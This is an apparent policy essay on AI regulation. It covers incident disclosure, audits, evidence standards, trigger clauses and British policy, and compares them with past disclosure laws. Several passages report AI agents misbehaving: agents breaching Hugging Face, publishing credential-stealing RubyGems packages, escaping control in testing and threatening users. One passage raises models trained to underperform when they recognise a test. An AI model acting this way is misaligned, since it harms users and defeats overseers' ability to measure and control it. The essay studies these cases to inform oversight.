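By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The number alone is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's agents are compared with other companies' agents. OpenAI may have worse models than its rivals, run more agents, monitor them better or be more open. If readers punish the company for publishing these cases, its competitors may learn to publish none. That would be roughly the opposite of unravelling, in which companies disclose because silence makes them look worse.

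A legislature that met in early July would have known almost nothing about the incidents of the previous two months. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The same gap in European law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report was doubtful under European law, as it was under California's.

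The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents that cause death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as hiring tools, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the four kinds of harm, only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The breach damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

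SB 53 avoids that problem. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines property as "tangible or intangible", so damage to data counts, but only if it exceeds $1 billion.

The European Commission has tried to close its own gap with guidance that treats a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, uses similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to inform the regulator about systemic risk, but neither the guidance nor the Code binds the courts.

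It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers internal models. The Act clearly covers models on the European market, but OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. LawAI thinks the law probably covered the whole incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, even though OpenAI released that model partway through it. If only the internal model had taken part, the duty would have been much less certain.

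OpenAI's conduct suggests that the uncertainty has consequences. LawAI notes that the company did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian health portal in June. The European regulator has far stronger powers than any American state, but it can use them only on incidents it knows about.

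### Ball's case for audits

The Carnegie guide to SB 53 by Singer and colleagues calls the law's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, and the guide acknowledges that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

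In his February essay proposing a remedy, Ball argued that AI companies now have to disclose their safety policies, but nobody has the job of checking that they follow them. He compared this to a law that made public companies disclose their accounts in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting an income figure, but investors couldn't tell whether it was right. They trust Walmart's real accounts because an independent firm has checked them against agreed principles, under public oversight.

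He still opposed government safety standards, but he thought independent checking was more important because companies would decide what went into their own safety plans. This is a stronger position than the one he and Kokotajlo took in 2024, when they relied on employees to expose a company that ignored its own plan.

The analogy with financial audits makes AI audits look slightly better than they are. An accountant checks the books against principles that took decades to develop, and income is a fairly well-defined quantity. An AI auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but has no comparable standard for deciding whether those tests were good enough.

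In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly third-party audits to SB 53 and approved the bill by nine votes to none, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act. Ball thought this was "probably for the better", because the drafts didn't specify who would perform the audits, what qualifications they would need or who would supervise them.

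Illinois has since answered some of those questions, though its audits do not begin until 2028. Even if California had kept its audit clause, it would have had no audit of OpenAI in July 2026. Removing the clause therefore did not deprive legislators of evidence about the Hugging Face breach, but it did take away the pressure on auditors and companies to prepare.

### How much an audit could establish

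Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than 40 that includes Ball, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At level 1, the best that outside assessors currently achieve, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company, including its internal use of models. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

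They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If they are right about what is feasible, a clean audit in the next few years can make a legislator more confident that the company is telling the truth, but it cannot rule out determined deception. The scale would at least show legislators that limit.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release. It would probably have missed the problems at OpenAI, which developed over about two months. They would therefore add automated monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident.

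Ball concedes that audits could do harm. They might cost so much that new companies cannot enter the market. The industry might capture the auditors and make them less rigorous, or auditors and established companies might lobby together for rules that keep newcomers out. Audits might also turn into box-checking.

Cost seems the least troubling of these. Ball estimates that audit fees average under 0.1 percent of a public company's revenue, a figure he got by having OpenAI's Codex analyse securities filings. At that rate, a company just above the $500 million threshold would pay about $500,000 a year. AI audits could easily cost several times as much while the methods are new, but a company of that size could still afford them. Smaller companies could stay exempt.

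Capture is a more serious risk, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. An auditor that loses one client may lose a fifth of its income, whereas a large accounting firm has thousands of clients. Illinois forbids companies to tie an auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor could still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

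Some advocates of audits stand to gain from them. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and Ball disclosed an unpaid advisory role at an auditing institute and a small stake in a company that insures AI risks. This is a reason to examine their cost estimates carefully, but it does little to weaken the basic argument for audits. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have been much easier to settle if someone independent had seen OpenAI's records.

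Box-checking is the hardest problem to solve from outside, because an auditor who checks a company against its own vague framework will find little to object to. Audits could even strengthen the incentive to write vaguely, since they make it more likely that someone will catch a broken promise. They would work much better if states also required a minimum level of detail in frameworks, which none of the three has done.

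### What a legislator could learn from the mandated disclosures

A legislator who had only the documents that SB 53 requires, and none of the voluntary reports, could answer some useful questions.

| Question | Can the mandated disclosures answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does each large developer have a plan for catastrophic risk, and what does it cover? | Yes, from the published frameworks |
| What did a company report finding when it assessed a model it has released? | Yes, in summary and in the company's own words |
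| Did the company follow its plan? | Rarely, because nobody independent has to check |
| Would the plan prevent a catastrophe? | No |
| How often do models escape control during testing? | No, unless someone is hurt or the deception clause clearly applies |
| What risks come from models in internal use? | Only through confidential summaries, which the legislator may never see |

The published plans can support one kind of rule, one that requires a precaution every large developer's framework already includes, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Such a rule would add little burden and stop any developer from quietly dropping the precaution. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that agreed standards for dangerous behaviour do not yet exist and that the law's disclosures are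 supposed to help policymakers write better ones.

The disclosures are much weaker evidence for a rule that goes beyond what companies already do. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. Before requiring stricter isolation during tests, for example, a legislator would want to know how often isolation had failed, at which companies and under what safeguards. In 2026, almost everything legislators knew about such failures came from companies that had chosen to disclose them.

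## What evidence is enough, and who must act on it

A legislature that wants to go beyond the precautions companies already take will have to act on incomplete evidence. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a legislature should require, and few laws oblige anyone to decide whether to act once the evidence has been gathered.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he demanded an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors similarly argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that governments should adopt a "highly committal" policy only against risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger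 it adds beyond that of earlier technology.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn most about harms they can measure in a laboratory, and few of AI's effects on society can be measured there. There is also no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the disaster on its tenth.

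Casper and colleagues were also suspicious of motives. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research as a way to delay regulation, and five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 article had business ties that it did not disclose. A note was later added that several had unlisted affiliations, but it gave no details. Readers should have been told about those ties, but they do not make the argument wrong.

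The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. When Bommasani's group expanded its argument in July 2025, it acknowledged that industries had used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction. The group asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

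### Evidence from before the harm

The experts Newsom enlisted after the veto published their advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Five of them, including Bommasani, had also signed the 2024 article. The experts count historical comparisons, computer models, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

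One of their comparisons is with the early internet. By the 1970s researchers were warning that computer networks were insecure, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from one year. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which remained when the internet became a commercial network.

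Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to build safety into a technology may not last, while Dean Ball's argument from path dependency supports waiting. Laws and technologies can both become hard to change, so the better choice depends on which does so faster, and nobody has measured this for AI.

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy also defended acting on predictions. *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) gives the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt although it had been quiet for more than a century. Both comparisons make forecasts of AI catastrophe look somewhat stronger than they are. Physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb from well-tested theory, and geologists had studied many other volcanoes. No equally tested theory predicts when people will lose control of an AI system. A prediction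 should count as evidence, but how much it counts should depend on how well its method has performed before.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on the cost of the rule. If a strict rule costs 10 and prevents a harm of 60, it is better than doing nothing once the chance of that harm exceeds one in six. If a rule prevents the same harm at a cost of 3, the chance only has to exceed one in twenty. This supports asking for better evidence before adopting a very burdensome policy, as the 2024 article did, but requiring equally strong evidence for every AI law would block some low-cost rules worth having.

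### Duties that need no proof of danger

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is a process requirement. They argue that ignorance about AI risks may justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to impose process requirements immediately.

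They list fifteen measures that a government could adopt without first proving that AI is dangerous. These include a public AI institute, a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and reports on security, computing power and shutdown procedures. SB 53 has since covered several of them, but it does not require registration or independent assessment.

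A less familiar measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers now advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent may later use the document against them in court. If courts could make this comparison, sparse documentation would also look bad. This would help with vague safety frameworks, since a company that promised only "appropriate" testing would have to explain why its competitor could promise more.

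Developers might object that these duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if they do, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers to act, and that a democratic society hardly needs protection from knowledge about the products it uses. This reply is convincing in principle, but a company that expects its test results to bring restrictions still has a motive to test less. Independent assessments would solve much of that problem.

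Bommasani and colleagues recommend many of the same measures for California, so the main participants in this debate largely agree on what governments should do first. They disagree about how far to trust existing evidence and the companies that produce it. None specifies how much evidence should be enough for a substantive rule to take effect. In July 2025, Bommasani's group suggested that governments decide in advance how to respond to particular evidence, as they already do in disaster and economic policy, but left the details to future work.

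### Ordinary legislation

Governments usually turn information into a rule by passing a new law. A legislator who reads a worrying report drafts a bill, committees amend it, both chambers pass the same text, and the governor or president signs it. Legislators decide whether to start this process, so they can ignore the report.

Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in California in February 2024 and the day SB 53 took effect. Developers released several generations of models in that time. Opponents can stop a bill by defeating it in either chamber or persuading the governor to veto it, so supporters have to win at every stage. Opponents can also get the part they dislike removed, as happened to SB 53's audit requirement. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills.

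### An agency with power to make rules

A legislature can also pass a law authorising an agency to write detailed rules later. An American federal agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments, answers them and issues a final version. This often takes a year or more, but the agency can respond to new evidence without waiting for another statute. New York's AI office has a narrow form of this power, which covers disclosure duties but not safety standards for models.

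Companies can challenge a rule in court by arguing that the agency exceeded its authority or ignored important comments. A change of government can stop a rule just as effectively, as happened with the Commerce Department's reporting rule. A statute would have given that rule a firmer basis than an executive order, though a president could still have appointed officials who declined to use it.

Agency officials also have to want to act. Unless the statute sets a deadline, they can study a problem indefinitely, and a court will rarely order them to finish.

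### A fixed review date

A law can instead set a date when someone must review the evidence again. The weakest kind of review only produces a report for the legislature, which doesn't have to act on it. SB 53's yearly reports are an example.

In a stronger version, a statute could require disclosure for, say, two years and then impose a safety standard unless the legislature votes to cancel it. The standard's opponents, rather than its supporters, would then have to win a vote. Illinois's audit requirement works roughly like this, because the audits begin in 2028 without another vote.

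A predictable date gives companies time to prepare and auditors a reason to train. But the date does not depend on how the technology develops, so a dangerous capability may appear a year before the review, or the standard may take effect when there is still nothing for it to prevent. Legislators can also postpone the date, and companies will know when to lobby for a delay.

### A rule with a trigger

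A conditional rule takes effect when a particular event happens. The legislature makes the political decision in advance, and someone else later determines whether the condition is met. The rule can then apply within days.

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with the testing organisation METR, explained the voluntary version in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if one of its models has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about the future can support the same promise. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards soon after, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the company to do little more than run tests. Ball and Kokotajlo's agreement on disclosure had a similar appeal, but it did not settle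 what would come next.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets out criteria for a good trigger, which he calls a tripwire. The capability should have a plausible path to harm, be possible soon, and be detectable by a test. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need preparation, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away. The possible damage should have a real chance of exceeding $100 billion, or a substantial chance of exceeding $10 billion. His six candidates include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research itself.

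Voluntary triggers have a poor record so far. Four companies have retreated from their promises to pause. The LessWrong post *Retroactive if-then commitments* describes promises people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause. Companies have not broken these promises, because nobody made them in 2020, but the exercise shows how easily people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

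Two existing laws contain part of the idea. SB 53 makes the triggers in a large developer's safety framework legally binding until the developer changes them. The EU's AI Act has a trigger that companies cannot change, but this threshold for systemic risk is based on computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process regulation because a mistake usually just causes some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that could keep a model off the market needs a better measure of danger than computing power.

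In 2024 Karnofsky thought it was too early for governments to prescribe specific triggers. He imagined this might become possible in about two years, after companies had experimented and outside auditors had begun checking them. Those two years have passed, but independent audits are still at an early stage.

### An example of a trigger clause

The following illustrative clause is based on Karnofsky's weapons example. In it, "novice" means someone with a university education but no specialist training in biology or weapons.

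> Before a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model or puts it into general use among its own staff, the AI safety agency shall test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The agency shall give at least 100 novices the model, without its safeguards and with the best available tools, and another 100 the internet but no AI model. Both groups shall attempt a secret, harmless laboratory task as difficult as the hardest steps in making such a weapon. If the novices with the model succeed more often than the others by at least five percentage points, or if the developer obstructs the test, the developer shall not release the model or put it into general use until independent testers have tried and failed to get such help from it. The developer shall also protect the model's weights to the agency's published standard. A developer that already meets these two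 requirements need not wait for the test result. The developer may appeal to a panel of three independent scientists, which shall decide within 30 days, or may pay for a second test with at least 400 novices in each group, but the two requirements apply in the meantime. If the agency has announced no result after 120 days, the developer may have an accredited laboratory run the test, and the agency shall accept the result.

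The clause assigns measurement to a public agency because a developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. But a government can disable the clause by understaffing the agency or ordering it to stop work, as reportedly happened to the American testing institute in June 2026. Paragraph 6 stops an idle agency from blocking every release, but it lets developers choose the laboratory, and a laboratory that wants repeat business may be lenient. The agency could reduce that risk by assigning laboratories at random.

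Testing 200 people for every new model would also be slow and expensive. Karnofsky suggests starting with simple biology questions, because a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to advise a weapon-maker. This screening stopped being much help some time ago. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. The exemption in paragraph 1 is more useful, since it lets a developer skip the wait by adopting the safeguards. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

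A developer could game the threshold by training a model to do badly when it recognises a test. The agency would need skilled researchers and enough time to get the model's best performance. A developer could also stop just short of 10²⁶ training operations so that its model would not legally be a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers provide for updating such thresholds and for replacing the measure if it stops working.

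The choice of comparison group could also keep the trigger from ever being met. If the group's members could use last year's AI models, each new model might add only two or three percentage points, even if the total help from AI had become enormous. The clause therefore gives the comparison group only the internet. This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues mean by marginal risk, which they measure against earlier technologies such as search engines.

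Suppose one novice in ten can complete the task with only the internet. If the model doesn't help at all, chance will still produce a gap of five points or more in about one test in seven. If the model doubles the success rate to two in ten, about one test in seven will miss the effect. Raising the trigger from five points to ten would reduce false alarms to about one test in eighty, but nearly half of tests would then miss the dangerous model.

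A larger test reduces both errors, which is why paragraph 5 offers one as a second test. With 400 people in each group and a five-point trigger, a useless model fails about 1 percent of the time and the dangerous one passes about 2 percent of the time. A developer with a harmless model would lose some months and the price of the retest, but would probably be cleared in the end. The clause does less to catch dangerous models that pass the first test, because no developer will ask for a second test after passing. A legislature that fears a catastrophe more than a delay should require the larger test from the start.

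A developer that fails will probably argue that the laboratory task was easier than making a real weapon. Scientists are better placed than judges to decide this, so the appeal goes to a panel first. No such panel existed to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The clause also keeps the safeguards in force during the appeal, so the developer has no reason to prolong it. The developer could still ask a court to suspend the safeguards, and if the judge agreed, the model could go on sale while the case continued.

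A well-drafted clause would still cover only one danger. Karnofsky warns that such commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. A single country's law would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Karnofsky suggests that voluntary commitments include an exception for a company about to be overtaken by a less careful rival. Such an exception would be risky in a statute, because every developer would have a reason to claim that a rival was catching up.

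### Britain's promise without a trigger

Britain adopted a learn-first approach to AI regulation before any American state did. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, without a new law. The government would monitor the results and expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but it set no date and named no finding that would oblige it to act.

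Later that year Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with their developers' cooperation. Britain did not require developers to disclose anything to the institute. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on fifteen measures in February 2025, Britain had adopted one, the institute. The European Union had adopted nine fully and five in part.

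The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government's first legislative programme repeated the promise in vaguer terms, without naming a bill. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues thought a draft might appear within months. By that June, ministers had postponed the legislation for at least another year to prepare a broader bill.

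Pressure grew in the autumn of 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body in charge of coordinating it. More than 70 members of both Houses asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government rejected the proposal (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

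In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. A few days later, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it passes, ministers could act on new evidence without waiting for another bill, but they could also leave the power unused.

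The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the British system. The government had no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt deployment, and incident reporting was not mandatory. The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, but it is not a regulator, and companies can refuse to cooperate with it.

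On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham that it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this aloud to senior members of Parliament the next day, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He also told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a longer extract from the same session, shows Burnham adding that people at the leading AI companies were themselves calling for intervention.

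Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four principles for countries to agree on: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. When members asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

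A reasonable argument for that order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an international agreement could achieve more than a British law. But a lack of expertise hardly explains the delay. Britain had one of the world's best-funded testing institutes, which warned the prime minister directly. He took the warning seriously enough to read it to Parliament, but British law did not require him to do anything more.

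Even a modest trigger would have changed that. A law passed after the white paper could have required ministers, within six months of such a warning, to introduce a bill or explain to Parliament why they would not. After the letter of 29 November, ministers would have had until late May 2027 to do so. Burnham instead hopes to agree the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, four years and eight months after the white paper.

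## What happened when other industries had to disclose first

Supporters of disclosure expect legislators to act on good information even when no law obliges them to. Governments have tried disclosure in other industries for decades, so this expectation can be checked against the results. In three well-known American cases, binding rules came four to ten years after a disclosure law. In other cases, little followed or companies withheld the evidence.

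### Trans fat labels

Food manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oils by treating vegetable oil with hydrogen. This process produces trans fat, which causes heart disease. Since January 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required companies to print the amount of trans fat on food labels. Many companies changed their recipes rather than print a high number. The FDA estimated that average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003, when it issued the labelling rule, to 1.3 grams in 2010 and 1.0 gram in 2012.

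In June 2015, nine years after the labels appeared, the FDA ordered companies to stop using the oils unless it approved a specific use. Most had until June 2018 to comply, and the last deadline passed in January 2021, according to the FDA's *Trans Fat* page.

The labels clearly changed what Americans ate, but there is much less evidence that they caused the ban. The FDA based its decision on feeding trials and long-term studies of diet and disease, and stated in its order (Federal Register, 2015) that it did not rely on the intake estimates. One pooled analysis of almost 140,000 people found that each additional 2 percent of energy from trans fat raised the risk of coronary heart disease by 23 percent. Researchers did not need the labels to discover this. A consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), petitioned the FDA in 2004 to act against the oils, before the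 labels were compulsory.

The labels probably helped by making a ban cheaper. By 2015 companies had already removed about 85 percent of artificial trans fat, according to CSPI, which credited the combination of labels, lawsuits and local bans. New York City's restaurants had shown that the oils were fairly easy to replace. The FDA estimated that removing the rest would cost $6.2 billion over 20 years and bring $140 billion in benefits, though its estimates of the benefits ranged from $11 billion to $440 billion.

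The success of the labels also gave opponents an argument against going further. Some told the FDA that Americans already ate less trans fat than the limit nutrition experts recommended. Others preferred better labels, consumer education or voluntary reductions. The FDA could reject these alternatives without a new law from Congress because existing law lets an ingredient skip FDA approval only while qualified experts generally agree that it is safe. Once that consensus was gone, a company that wanted to keep using the oils had to prove them safe.

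### New York City's buildings

New York City's energy disclosure law, like SB 53, passed after a stronger proposal failed. In 2009 Mayor Michael Bloomberg wanted to make the owners of large buildings pay for energy-saving improvements, but he dropped that requirement after they objected to the cost. The city council kept the reporting requirement in Local Law 84, under which owners of most buildings larger than 50,000 square feet had to submit their energy and water use every year. The city published the results.

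Owners entered their figures into the same free federal software, which calculates energy use per square foot, so anyone could compare one office tower with another. Evaluations of similar laws in American cities have mostly found energy savings of a few percent, which are hard to separate from the effect of improvements that owners would have made anyway.

In April 2019, ten years after the disclosure law, the council voted 45 to 2 for Local Law 97, which caps greenhouse gas emissions from most buildings larger than 25,000 square feet. The first caps took effect in 2024, and much stricter ones follow in 2030. An owner who exceeds the cap can be fined $268 for each excess tonne.

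Disclosure contributed more directly here than it did to the trans fat ban. The council set different caps for different types of building, and it needed to know what each type emitted to set them sensibly. The reports also let officials estimate how many owners would miss a given limit. The data helped the council design the rule, but the decision to cut emissions came from climate politics. In 2014 the city had already pledged to reduce its emissions by 80 percent by 2050, and buildings produced about two-thirds of them.

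### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* recounts that Congress responded with a right-to-know law in 1986. The law required American manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical they released, and it required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

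In April 1989, the EPA announced the first national totals, which covered 1987 (EPA, 1989). Industry had released or sent away for treatment about 22.5 billion pounds of chemicals, including 2.7 billion pounds released into the air. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), officials called the total "startling" and said it was certainly too low because smaller companies and some industries did not have to report.

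Campaigners were ready to use the data. Dean and Burke (1989) finished a report for the National Wildlife Federation four weeks after the date of the EPA data summary they used. They called the national programme for regulating toxic air pollutants "a total failure". EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* is nearly as harsh, noting that the programme had regulated only seven pollutants in its history. It uses the inventory's figure of 2.7 billion pounds to show how widespread the problem was.

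In November 1990, four years after the right-to-know law and 19 months after the first totals, Congress rewrote the programme. It listed 189 pollutants and ordered the EPA to set standards by fixed dates for the industries that emitted them. If the EPA missed a date by 18 months, the plants concerned had to apply for individual limits, so the process did not depend on the agency's willingness to set standards.

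Of the three cases, this one offers the best evidence that disclosure led to a rule, because both campaigners and officials cited the data. But Bhopal had alarmed Congress before any company filed a report. The 1990 amendments also dealt with acid rain and smog, which had their own supporters, and a president who wanted a clean air law had taken office in 1989. Congress might well have acted on toxic air pollution without the inventory, though perhaps less firmly.

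The EPA also used the inventory to encourage voluntary cuts. *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990* (Grayson, 1992) describes the agency's 33/50 initiative, which aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 high-priority chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade.

The true size of that fall is disputed because companies estimate and report their own releases. In 2006, researchers compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural data sets, about 30 percent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern that people who guess or invent numbers rarely reproduce. The monitor readings fit this kind of pattern, but the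 companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not.

*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) argues that reporting may have improved since then for at least one of those chemicals, lead. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the alarming data were wrong.

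A legislator can tolerate such errors when asking whether a problem is large. Even half the reported total for 1987 would have been more than 11 billion pounds. The errors matter much more when she asks whether companies have improved enough to make a rule unnecessary, because a reported fall of 20 percent could come entirely from a new estimation method.

### Nanomaterials and the original chemicals law

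Nanomaterials contain structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. At that size, a familiar substance can become stronger or more reactive, and possibly more toxic. In the 2000s, the British and American governments both asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made or used, so that later decisions about regulation would rest on better evidence.

Britain's environment department, Defra, started its scheme first, in September 2006. Defra (2009) said that there was very little evidence about the risks, and that gathering some would allow "a more informed debate about the nature of appropriate controls". The argument for AI disclosure today is almost exactly the same. By late 2008 the scheme had received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities.

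The EPA opened its own scheme in January 2008. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the scheme at more than 30 meetings. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). The EPA estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale were missing from these reports. Most of the reports described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment.

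In the second part of the scheme, companies would help produce new safety data, but only four joined. The EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". It still judged the scheme a success so far, because it had learned a good deal in less than a year. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) cited the same numbers as proof of failure. The Fund had the better case, because a regulator mainly needed the hazard data that companies had left out.

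In Britain, the Royal Society recommended that Defra look into a mandatory scheme, according to its *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food*. But ministers remained reluctant. In the July 2010 House of Lords debate *Nanotechnologies and Food*, a minister offered a discussion group with industry and a public list of products containing nanomaterials, but resisted mandatory reporting of foods still in development.

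The EPA made reporting compulsory nine years after its voluntary scheme began. Its *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report once on each form of a material, using information they already have or can reasonably obtain, but does not require testing. The EPA said it would use the reports to decide whether to take further action, "including additional information collection". The voluntary scheme had led to compulsory reporting but no general safety rule for nanomaterials already on the market.

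The EPA treated new chemicals differently. American law requires a company to notify the agency before making a chemical that is not on the national inventory, and the EPA classed carbon nanotubes as new. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports that the agency has reviewed more than 160 such notices since 2005. It has restricted uses, required protective equipment, limited releases into the environment and ordered tests. The science was equally uncertain for both groups of materials, but the EPA could act on a new chemical before the company started selling it.

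Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally could not order a company to test a chemical already on sale until it showed that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. But it often could not show the risk without test results. Over about three decades, it required tests on only about 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when the law began.

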